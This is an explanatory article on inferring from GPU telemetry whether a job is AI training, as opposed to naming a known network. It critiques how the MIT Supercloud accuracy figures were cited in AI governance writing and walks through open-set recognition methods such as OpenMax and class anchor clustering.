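# Closed-set model identification versus open-world detection of AI training

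## What is the difference between naming a known network and detecting training?

Workload classification means inferring what kind of computation a processor is performing from measurements of the processor, without reading the program's code or data. Researchers have tried it on graphics processing units (GPUs), the main hardware used for AI. Operators of shared supercomputers want to identify the programs on their machines to run them efficiently. People who work on AI governance want to know whether a set of chips is training an AI model, including one that no outsider has seen before. Both groups start from similar data, often use the same algorithms, and report accuracy, so it is easy to mistake a result on one problem for a result on the other.

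### Jobs and telemetry

A cluster is a group of linked computers that can share a task. Users submit programs to it, and software called a scheduler assigns each run of a program, known as a GPU job, to one or more GPUs. Large jobs run on many GPUs, so one job can produce several recordings. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs that yielded more than 17,000 separate GPU recordings.

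Telemetry is the stream of regular readings a processor produces while it works. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of NVIDIA's built-in counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. None of these identifies the computation by itself. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), for example, defines GPU utilisation as the share of the last sampling period in which at least one kernel (a small program on the GPU) was running, so a chip at 100% could be training a language model, mining cryptocurrency or rendering a film.

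Classifiers therefore work from patterns, such as how regularly the power draw rises and falls and the memory activity at the same time. An external instrument can detect faster patterns than the built-in counters can. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU and took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time.

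### Training and inference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a neural network as a model of interconnected nodes in layers that learns patterns by adjusting the connections between them. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit a body of data. Inference applies the trained weights to new input, as when a chatbot writes a reply.

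A training step has three phases. The forward pass computes an output from a batch of data. The backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update makes training stand out most. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, which leaves a quieter stretch in the current.

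Training can be hard to separate from inference. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that developers now combine several phases of training with synthetic data generation and learning from human feedback. Such a job may spend much of its time producing text and only occasionally update weights, so an experimenter has to decide what counts as training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, divides recordings into five-second windows, counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, and excludes windows with only part of a step from the detection rates. Some of Kimpson's training runs compute every update and then discard it, and an observer can tell from telemetry that updates were computed but not whether anyone kept them.

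Training detection means deciding whether a job is updating a model's weights, regardless of which program or model it runs. Training includes both training from scratch and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data.

### Four tasks with different answers

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Here, each example is a telemetry recording of a job, paired with the job's correct label. Given a new recording, the classifier computes a score for each label it has learned and uses the scores to determine its answer. The examples are called the classifier's training data, whether or not the jobs they record were AI training. A class is known if it appears in these examples and unknown otherwise.

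All four tasks in the table take the telemetry of a job as input.

| Task | Examples to learn from | Permitted answers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | Labelled runs from a fixed list of classes | One label from the list | The true label is on the list |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled runs from a list of classes | One label from the list, or "unknown" | Other classes will turn up, and their telemetry will differ from that of the known classes |
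| Novelty detection | Runs of familiar work, with or without labels | "Familiar" or "unfamiliar" | The examples cover everything that ought to count as familiar |
| Training detection | Runs of many programs, each labelled as training or not | "Training" or "not training" | New training jobs share measurable features with the training jobs among the examples |

*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains that a closed-set classifier always returns the likeliest class on its list, even when the input belongs to none of them. Suppose the list holds three networks and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to one because the method assumes the job is one of the three. The 0.6 is relative to the other two candidates, so it would be a mistake to read it as a 60% chance that the job is the first network.

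Open-set recognition drops that assumption. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) requires a classifier to classify members of the known classes accurately and to deal effectively with members of classes that were absent from the examples it learned from. Novelty detection only decides whether work is unfamiliar, so its output is yes or no even when the familiar work comes from many classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats naming the known classes as the only difference between open-set recognition and novelty detection with several classes.

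Training detection does not fit neatly into this family. Its list of labels is complete, since every job either is updating weights or is not, and in that narrow sense it is a closed problem. But the range of programs behind each label is open. Yang and colleagues distinguish a semantic shift, which brings in new classes that the classifier has no correct label for, from a covariate shift, which changes the inputs while the labels stay the same. A network of a new design is a semantic shift for a classifier that names networks, which can at best leave it unnamed. For a training detector, the same network is a covariate shift, because one of the two labels is still correct and the detector should output it.

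### Unknown does not mean training

Whether a program is known and whether it is training are separate facts about a job, and all four combinations occur.

| | Training | Not training |
|---|---|---|
| Known program | A labelled run of ResNet, an image-recognition network | An inference server that the operator has already benchmarked |
| Unknown program | The training run of a new language model | A new simulation of fluid flow |

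In the bottom row, only the training detector gives the language model and the fluid simulation different labels. A closed-set classifier wrongly labels each job as a network on its list. A flawless open-set recogniser returns "unknown" for both, and a flawless novelty detector returns "unfamiliar" for both. Those last two systems have done their own tasks correctly, but their outputs don't distinguish the job a regulator cares about from a routine physics simulation.

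A program also moves from the bottom row to the top as soon as somebody adds its runs to the classifier's examples, even though the job itself hasn't changed. Whether a program is "unknown" depends as much on the classifier's data as on the program.

Kimpson fitted a novelty detector to recordings of one GPU idling, reading prompts (prefill) and generating text (decode), with no examples of training. The detector flagged every window of ordinary training in the development data, and on a separate test day it flagged only 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson then cut the reference recordings down to decode alone. The detector still flagged training, but it also flagged every prefill window, and its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle. Idling is very different from training, but it set off the alarm because it was no longer in the reference recordings.

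A detector that flags unfamiliar programs makes sense under an agreement that lists what a machine may run, because anything off the list is a breach or at least warrants an inspection. On a commercial cloud, customers bring new programs every day, so most of the detector's alerts would show only that a customer was running something new.

### A name is neither necessary nor sufficient

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded seventeen language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training. Naming one of these models correctly would not reveal whether it was being trained or serving users. Their classifier first separates AI work from everything else, then divides the AI work into training and inference, without ever naming a model. On models absent from its training examples, it sorted recordings into these three groups with 97% accuracy. One GPU and seventeen models are a narrow basis for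 claims about every data centre, but the result shows that a detector can recognise training without identifying the network.

A naming classifier whose labels include the activity, such as "ResNet, training" and "ResNet, inference", can also tell whether a job is training, provided that every job belongs in the top row of the grid. The labelled jobs in the MIT data were all training runs of neural networks, so they fill a single cell, and a classifier that learns only from them has no examples of anything but training. Rahman and Tajdari nonetheless cite the MIT work as earlier evidence that telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing. Their own experiments do not depend on that evidence, because they ran inference, scientific computing, rendering and cryptocurrency mining alongside training.

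Errors do not carry over between the tasks either. If a classifier mistakes a training run of VGG, another image network, for one of ResNet, its naming score falls, but a detector that labels both as training makes no error. More seriously, a classifier could name every network on its list correctly and still mislabel every new fluid simulation as one of those networks in training.

### Counting the errors of a training detector

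Suppose that a detector examines 100 jobs, of which 20 are training. These invented results form a confusion matrix, a table that sets the true state of each job against the detector's output:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not training | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of training jobs that the detector fails to flag (2 out of 20, or 10%). The false-alarm rate is the share of non-training jobs that it flags (4 out of 80, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged jobs that really are training (18 out of 22, or about 82%). Prevalence is the share of all examined jobs that are training of the kind sought (20 out of 100, or 20%). Many papers give recall, or sensitivity, instead of the miss rate. Recall and the miss rate add up to 100%, so the recall of 98.90% that Rahman and Tajdari report for undisguised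 jobs is a miss rate of 1.10%.

Accuracy, the share of all jobs that the detector classifies correctly, is 94% in this example. This figure is hard to interpret without the rest of the table, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 80 out of 100 jobs correctly while missing every training run. Precision also needs careful interpretation because it is calculated from both rows of the matrix, so it changes with prevalence even if the detector stays the same.

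Most detectors give each job a score and flag it if the score is above a decision threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but misses more training. With a higher threshold, the detector above might flag 15 of the 20 training jobs and 1 of the others. Its false-alarm rate would drop to about 1% and its precision would rise to 94%, but it would miss a quarter of the training jobs. A lower threshold might catch all 20 but raise 12 false alarms. The right threshold depends on what the detector is used for. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to miss less of it, and a cloud provider to prefer a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

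### Who needs which answer

The name of a network is useful in itself to the operator of a research cluster. Tang and colleagues want to match jobs to suitable hardware, improve scheduling and find waste. If a new job looks like U-Net, a network for marking out regions in images, the operator can use earlier U-Net runs to estimate how much memory the job will need. A wrong name makes the cluster somewhat less efficient. Where most users run a modest number of standard networks, a fixed list may describe the workload fairly well.

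Knowing a network's name is of little use to a cloud provider or regulator checking compliance with a rule on large training runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of rules based on computing power, found that every existing scheme ties its duties to training and none to inference. The developers these rules cover are also the most likely to be running a model that isn't on any list of known models. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) treat as unsolved whether the data providers already collect can reliably show that a training job exceeds a given amount of computation.

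*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, begins by separating AI work from other jobs, because graphics and scientific programs use the same chips. It then divides AI work by stage: design, training, later enhancement such as fine-tuning, and deployment. Errors matter more here than in scheduling, and the study warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high in live use, because reporting an innocent customer to the authorities can have serious consequences. It also distinguishes the class of a job from its magnitude, the amount of computation the job uses. A student who fine-tunes a small model overnight is training in the sense defined above, but a rule on large training runs must exclude that job.

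## What did the accuracy figures for identifying networks measure?

Writers on AI governance have cited an accuracy of 95% as evidence that a cloud provider could recognise AI training from telemetry. The figure comes from 2022 experiments on data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Classifiers in those experiments chose a neural network's name from a fixed list, and every job in the data was a training run.

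### The MIT challenge

The supercomputer, TX-Gaia, has 224 GPU nodes (linked machines) with two NVIDIA V100 chips in each. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) released the system's monitoring logs so that other researchers could work on scheduling, wasted capacity, failure prediction and policy violations. MIT counts 460,497 jobs in the logs, of which 98,177 requested GPUs for work including training and inference. Only a small part of the data has labels for what the jobs computed.

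Tang and colleagues made that labelled part themselves by running well-known networks on the cluster and noting which network each job contained. The resulting 3,430 jobs cover ten families of network. Four families process images and account for about 86% of the jobs, including 1,431 from U-Net. Two language models, BERT and DistilBERT, add about 360 jobs. The remaining 131 belong to four graph networks, which process data about connected objects such as the atoms in a molecule. Counting each version of a network separately gives 26 classes, nine of them versions of U-Net.

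The team cut a window of about 60 seconds from each GPU's recording, containing 540 readings from each of seven sensors: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature and power draw. They prepared seven datasets this way, one with the first minute of each recording, one with the middle minute, and five with a minute from a random position. In each dataset, 80% of the windows are for training the classifier and 20% are for testing it.

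Entries were judged only on accuracy. MIT News' *Taking a magnifying glass to data center operations* gave a target of 95% accuracy in identifying the type of job. A single overall score can hide failure on a rare class. The four graph networks make up less than 4% of the jobs, so if their share of the recordings is similar, a classifier could misidentify all of them and still score 96%.

### From 3,780 readings to 28 numbers

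A window of 540 readings from seven sensors contains 3,780 numbers, many of them nearly identical to their neighbours. Tang and colleagues tried two ways of condensing them. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the readings with a smaller set of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. The other method gave the best result. It uses covariances, which measure how the readings from two sensors vary together.

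The covariance method first puts all the sensors on a common scale, so that watts, degrees and megabytes are comparable and zero stands for an average reading. Let x_ti be the scaled reading of sensor i at moment t. For each pair of sensors i and j, the method multiplies their readings at each moment and adds up the products:

C_ij = x_1i x_1j + x_2i x_2j + … + x_540,i x_540,j

The sum is large and positive if the two sensors tend to be above or below average at the same time. It is negative if one tends to be high while the other is low, and close to zero if they are unrelated. When i and j are the same sensor, the sum measures how much that sensor varies from the average. Seven sensors give seven of these single-sensor sums and 21 sums for pairs of different sensors, or 28 in total.

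These sums don't depend on the order of the readings, so shuffling the 540 moments would leave all 28 numbers the same. A classifier that uses them can learn that power and memory activity rise together more in one network than in another, but it can't learn the rhythm of the training steps.

The table gives the accuracy of the main methods in per cent. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by checking values against a series of thresholds. A support vector machine (SVM) learns boundaries between classes. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series one step at a time, so it can use the order of the readings.

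| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, covariances | 81.80 | 93.02 | 90.01–90.90 |
| Random forest, PCA | 83.17 | 89.76 | 85.58–86.69 |
| SVM, covariances | 67.24 | 73.21 | 70.55–71.66 |
| SVM, PCA | 82.13 | 80.84 | 75.29–76.78 |
| LSTM, one layer | 82.57 | 92.09 | 90.81 |

The random forest on covariances was the most accurate on the middle minute, slightly ahead of the LSTM. The LSTM's figures may be a little too high, because Tang and colleagues trained it for up to 1,000 passes through the data and reported its best validation accuracy. The best of many scores tends to be partly due to luck.

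No method scored above about 83% accuracy on data from the first minute of a job. The team suggests this is because jobs spend that time loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whichever network follows. This matters to anyone who wants to identify a job early enough to act on it.

XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors, reached 88.47% accuracy on one of the random datasets. Two of its three most useful features were the variation in GPU utilisation and the variation in power draw. The third, according to the paper, was the covariance between GPU and CPU utilisation, but the challenge datasets contain no CPU sensor, so "CPU utilisation" may be a mistake for GPU memory utilisation.

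### Passing 95%

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used the whole recording of each job, because a one-minute window leaves out most of a long job. They divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 equal slices and calculated the mean or standard deviation of each sensor within each slice. With 100 slices, a ten-hour job yields averages over six minutes and a ten-minute job yields averages over six seconds. Both jobs produce 700 numbers, which PCA reduces to 512 or 256 before classification.

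The best classifiers using these summaries reached at least 95% accuracy. A related method, which keeps the strongest repeating frequencies in each recording, scored slightly lower. Weiss and colleagues report a five-point gain over earlier methods, but the baseline is their own best score on short windows, about 90%. The gain over the 93.02% in the original challenge is about two points. They also don't state how many classes they used. If they grouped the 26 versions into ten families, their task was easier and their score is not comparable with the challenge's.

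A classifier that needs the whole recording can only be used after the job has finished. An operator can use it to review completed jobs, but not to decide whether to stop one that is running. Weiss and colleagues list early classification as a desirable next step.

The organisers' later review, *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025), describes a workshop with dozens of participants and short courses in which undergraduates worked on problems including workload classification, but it gives no new accuracy figure. Other researchers have used the logs to forecast electricity demand. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) found that jobs longer than a day accounted for 70% of the cluster's GPU-hours, and that changes in the number of GPUs in use explained only 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes. The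 rest came from changes within running jobs. If a job's power draw varies that much, one minute of data may represent the job poorly, which would help explain why whole recordings gave better results.

Tang and colleagues chose how many labelled jobs to run for each network, so these jobs aren't a sample of what the cluster's users were doing, though they are easy to mistake for one. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) describes the dataset's workload as dominated by vision networks and gives the figure of 1,431 U-Net jobs, but that count doesn't show how often anyone else at MIT used U-Net.

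### Every labelled job was training

Tang and colleagues describe their examples as "manually labelled AI training jobs". A program that ignored the telemetry and always answered "training" would be 100% accurate as a training detector on this data. It would miss no training jobs, and its precision would also be 100%, because every example is a training job.

The same program would be useless in a real data centre because it would flag every simulation and every chatbot as training. The MIT data can't be used to show this because they contain no non-training jobs. The false-alarm rate is therefore undefined for any classifier tested on them, however good it is.

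An accuracy of 95% also doesn't imply a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the other 5% of cases, the classifier named the wrong network, such as VGG16 instead of VGG19, which wouldn't be an error for a training detector. A detector's false alarms would come from kinds of jobs missing from the labelled data, and their rate could be far below or far above 5%.

The wider logs do contain inference and other computing, but those jobs are unlabelled, so nobody can check a detector's answers on them. The MIT Datacenter Challenge website lists sorting jobs into traditional supercomputing and AI training as a separate, possible challenge. Tang and colleagues also planned to add labelled scientific programs to what they called an initial release.

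Someone who had built a training detector from other data could still run it on these 3,430 labelled jobs to measure its miss rate for the networks and chips that MIT used in 2021. They would need a different dataset to measure its false-alarm rate.

### Recordings of one job in both halves of the data

The scores may be too high even as a measure of how well networks can be identified from telemetry. Each GPU in a job has its own recording, so Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 recordings from 3,430 jobs, an average of nearly six per job. They divided the recordings with StratifiedShuffleSplit, which shuffles examples at random and keeps each class's share the same in the training and test portions, but does not keep recordings of the same job together. Tang and colleagues also split their data 80/20, and neither paper mentions keeping all of a job's recordings in the same portion.

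If the recordings were divided individually, most of those in the test set would have another recording from the same job in the training set. For a test recording from a job with k recordings, the chance of this is roughly 1 − 0.2^(k−1), which is 80% for a job on two GPUs and over 99% for a job on four.

Recordings from the same training run may look very much alike. In the most common way of sharing a run, each GPU holds a copy of the same network and processes a different part of each batch of data in step with the others, so their recordings rise and fall together. The recordings can also share features unrelated to the network, such as the temperature of the machine room that day. A classifier could therefore name the right network by matching a test recording to another from the same run, without having learned what distinguishes that network in general. K-nearest neighbours, one of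 the three algorithms that Weiss and colleagues tested, works directly by matching: it finds the seven or nine training examples most similar to the new one and takes a vote among their labels.

This problem, known as data leakage, can inflate a classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose three quarters of the test recordings have a related recording in the training data, and the classifier identifies all of these correctly but only 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on new jobs, which is what an operator would care about, is 80%.

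It is unknown whether anything like this happened at MIT. Any effect could be small if many jobs used a single GPU, or if the classifiers would have done just as well on entirely new jobs. Accuracy was about ten points lower for the first minute of recordings, even though recordings of the same run share a machine room then as much as later. This is some evidence that the classifiers relied at least partly on the training computation itself, not only on leakage. Repeating the experiments with all recordings of a job on the same side of the train-test split would test for leakage directly, but neither paper reports doing this.

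Even with the data split by job, the recordings would be more uniform than ordinary cloud jobs. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that researchers in this field have mostly produced their labelled data by running the programs themselves, probably with more standardised software and datasets than real customers use. They have also used few hardware configurations. A classifier that recognises MIT's own ResNet script on a V100 might fail on someone else's version of ResNet on a newer chip.

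### What the scores do show

The results are still good evidence that telemetry carries information about the workload. The largest of the 26 classes, Inception4, has 243 of the 3,430 jobs, so a classifier that always answered Inception4 would be right about 7% of the time. A classifier that identified every job's family but always guessed that family's most common version would score about 35%. Both estimates assume that recordings are spread evenly over the jobs. To reach 93%, a classifier has to separate versions of the same network, such as VGG11 and VGG19, which differ mainly in their number of layers. Leakage may account for some of that success but is unlikely to account for all of it. The random forest used only 28 numbers per recording.

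This result is useful to a supercomputing centre because the sensors are already there and the calculations take little compute. It also gave researchers a reason to try the harder task of detecting training. If telemetry had looked the same for every network, they would have had less hope of using it to distinguish training from other work.

### How governance texts used the figures

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites Weiss and colleagues for 95% accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". This could mean telling ten architectures apart, which is close to what Weiss and colleagues did. It could also mean telling AI workloads from other workloads for each of ten architectures, which they did not attempt. The second reading is more natural in context, because the sentence appears in a discussion of whether a provider could identify large-scale training.

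The same passage lists reasons why the research may not apply to commercial clouds, including a warning about a 5% error rate. The 5% left over from the 95% accuracy figure consisted of training runs labeled as the wrong network, but the passage treats it as a rate of false reports to a regulator.

*Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers could probably detect large-scale training. It bases this partly on the 95% figure and partly on features specific to very large runs: tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic with the outside internet. The MIT experiments included none of these features, so the argument from scale needs separate evidence.

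A stronger version of the claim appeared two years later in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates twenty proposed mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. Its entry on workload classification cites *Governing Through the Cloud* for 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training across ten different model architectures". This wording changes the claim from naming the network in a training job to recognising that a job is training. Ansari also lists network bandwidth among the measurements behind the result, but Weiss and colleagues used only the seven GPU sensors.

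Ansari rates workload classification as "currently deployable" where customers are cooperative, and says that nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even for cooperative customers, the entry cites no experiment that separated training from inference. Its only other technical support is an analysis that proposes measuring what share of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. That measure might separate AI from other computing, but inference uses the same arithmetic as training. In the entry on power monitoring, Ansari notes that no published study had measured how often power-based training detection raises false alarms, and the 95% figure doesn't measure this either.

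Rahman and Tajdari cite the MIT challenge as earlier evidence that machine learning is distinguishable from other computing. They also say their own baseline replicates a finding by Tang and colleagues, among others, that training and inference can be told apart from work such as cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering. The MIT challenge contained no inference, mining or rendering, so it could not have shown this.

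## What happens to a job from outside the known classes, and how can a classifier reject it?

A classifier trained only on the MIT challenge data will label a fluid simulation as a neural network, because it has no other labels to choose from. It may also assign high confidence to the wrong label, and with some common classifiers the confidence rises as a job becomes less like the training data.

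### Why the classifier has to choose

Most neural-network classifiers compute a raw score, or logit, for each known class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With K known classes and scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of class i is:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all the known classes, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the input. If three known networks score 2, 1 and 0.5, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, so the first network gets 63%. Only the differences between the scores matter, so scores of −8, −9 and −9.5 would also give 63%, even if scores that low meant that the job looked like none of the three.

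In the simplest classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the readings with no constant added (a linear layer without bias). Multiplying every reading by five therefore multiplies every score by five. The scores in the example become 10, 5 and 2.5, and the confidence rises to 99%, although the input may now be far from the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input scaled up far enough enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there as it grows. The gaps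 between the scores then grow with distance, and the confidence in one class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that images can't, because each pixel has a maximum brightness. Telemetry is also bounded, since utilisation stops at 100% and a chip can draw only so much power. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any real job would receive 99% confidence, but it does mean that we can't rely on confidence to fall with distance from the training data. Confidence does fall with distance in some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, where each score is a sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from the training examples. When an input is far from every training example, all the scores are close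 to zero and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

The random forest, which did best in the original MIT challenge, levels off in confidence as readings move further from the training data, instead of rising to 100%. This is because, in each of its trees, a reading a hundred times higher than any in the training data takes the same branches as one just above the top threshold. The trees can still vote only for known classes, however. A split vote may come from an unfamiliar job, but it may equally come from a familiar one that falls between two similar networks, such as VGG16 and VGG19.

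### Open space and openness

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the problem its first formal definition. They call the region far from any training example open space, because nothing is known there that would justify a label. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a member of a class, and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space that the classifier accepts, and S a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The open-space risk is:

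R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the region a classifier accepts that is open space. Suppose a classifier measures only the power draw of a chip that can draw up to 700 watts. All its examples of one network lie between 200 and 250 watts, and anything more than 10 watts outside that range counts as open space. If the classifier labels every reading above 200 watts as that network, it accepts a range of 500 watts, of which 440 are open space, so the risk is 0.88. If it accepts only readings from 200 to 270 watts, the risk is 10/70, or about 0.14.

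An ordinary support vector machine is like the first of these classifiers, because it divides the space with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far away. A classifier could make the open-space risk very small by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of that risk and the error on the training data, with a constant that sets the balance. Their method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, which confines a class to the slab between them. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out that the class's region is still unbounded, because the slab extends without limit in the other directions.

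Open-space risk measures volume, but unknown jobs aren't spread evenly through that volume. A new language model might produce telemetry almost identical to that of BERT, one of the known networks. The classifier would accept it, but the error would add nothing to the open-space risk because the job lies next to the training examples. Scheirer and colleagues describe their formula for this risk as only one theoretical possibility.

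They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Training classes appear in the training data, target classes are the ones the classifier has to name, and testing classes are all the classes in the test, known and unknown. With 26 known networks and 100 unknown classes, openness is 1 − √(52/152), or about 0.41. With no unknown classes, it is zero.

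The formula depends on how people count classes. Grouping the 26 networks into their ten families without regrouping the 100 unknown classes raises openness to 0.59, although the jobs are the same. The formula also ignores how much the unknown classes resemble the known ones, which seems to matter more. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-Set Recognition* on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known example gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 0.18 to 0.59 but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Keeping 1,000 unknown classes but choosing ones closer in meaning to the known classes lowered AUROC by five or six points.

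### A threshold on confidence

The simplest way to reject a job is to set a minimum confidence. An operator runs the classifier on known jobs that it wasn't trained on, notes the highest probability for each, and picks the threshold that 95% of them exceed. The classifier then labels any new job below the threshold "unknown". With a threshold of 70%, it would reject the job with scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, and accept the one with scores of 10, 5 and 2.5.

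This procedure sets the share of known jobs that the classifier wrongly rejects at about 5%, but it doesn't control the share of unknown jobs wrongly accepted, because the operator had none to measure. The wrongful rejections may also be spread very unevenly across classes. In the MIT data, a threshold that keeps 95% of all known jobs could reject every job from the four rare graph networks. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues warn in *GHOST* that overall figures often hide what happens to individual classes.

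A classifier can also have low confidence because a job resembles two or more known classes. Mahdavi and Carvalho note that older classifiers with a reject option were built to handle this ambiguity, which is different from belonging to no known class. Given a run of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, a classifier might split the probability evenly between the two names and reject the run, even though both are on its list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Several image networks were less confident about ImageNet pictures containing objects from more than one known class than about other pictures of known classes. Confidence separated these multi-class pictures from pictures of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

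Vaze and colleagues recommend thresholding the highest raw score instead of the highest probability. Unknown images tend to produce weaker signals inside a network, and softmax removes much of that information. A raw-score threshold would distinguish scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 from scores of −8, −9 and −9.5, which softmax converts to the same probabilities. It doesn't help with an input whose large readings put it far from the known classes, because those readings also raise the highest score.

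### OpenMax

OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds an "unknown" class to a finished network. It asks whether the whole pattern of scores is normal for the class that came out on top. A shark, for example, usually also produces fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales. If a picture scores high for one shark and low for everything similar, it probably isn't a shark. The method has five steps:

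1. Run the network on its training examples and keep those it labels correctly. For each class, average their scores to find the centre of the class.
2. Measure how far each of these examples is from its centre, and fit a curve called a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest in each class.
3. For a new input, measure the distance d to the centre of each of the top-scoring classes. The curve converts it to W = 1 − e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ come from the fit. W is near 0 for an ordinary distance and near 1 for a distance greater than almost any in the training data.
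4. Multiply the score of each top class by 1 − rW, where r is a weight that is largest for the first-ranked class and falls with rank. Give the points removed in this way to the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including the unknown one. Reject the input if the unknown class wins, or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

The Weibull curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It suits this purpose because the decision concerns only the edge of each class. (The algorithm as printed has the exponential term in place of W, which would penalise the nearest inputs instead of the farthest. The accompanying text describes W.)

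The earlier example had scores of 2, 1 and 0.5. If the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and W is 0.9 for the first two classes, the first score loses 60% and drops to 0.8, the second loses 30% and drops to 0.7, and the third stays at 0.5. The unknown class receives the 1.5 points that the first two lost. Softmax over the four classes then gives it 43%, against 21% for the first class, so OpenMax rejects the job. The correction is larger for the input five times the size. If W is 1 for the first two classes, the unknown class receives 8.3 of the 17.5 points and a probability of 98%.

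Bendale and Boult tested this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling images", which are artificial pictures designed to produce high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about four points. The fooling images may account for much of that gain, because later benchmarks without them show little benefit. One of these benchmarks uses TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC on it of 57.6% for OpenMax and 57.7% for a plain softmax threshold.

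Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only when distance is measured between scores. Two jobs with very different telemetry can have similar scores, and the proof does not cover that case.

### Distance to class centres

Miller and colleagues think methods like OpenMax do poorly because of how the network was trained. Ordinary training rewards a network for scoring the right class above the others. It doesn't require examples of a class to lie close together, so the classes can spread out and leave little room between them for anything unknown. Class anchor clustering trains the network to group each class tightly.

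With N known classes, the network turns an input into N numbers. Each class has a fixed centre, or anchor, with 10 in its own position and 0 in all the others. Let d_j be the distance from the network's output to centre j, and let y be the correct class. Training minimises:

L = log(1 + Σ_(j≠y) e^(d_y − d_j)) + λ d_y

The first part is small when the output is much closer to the correct centre than to any other. The second part, with λ set to 0.1, pulls the output towards the correct centre regardless of its distance from the others. After training, the method moves each centre to the average position of the examples that the network labels correctly.

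For a new input, the method calculates a rejection score for each class:

γ_i = d_i × (1 − e^(−d_i) / Σ_k e^(−d_k))

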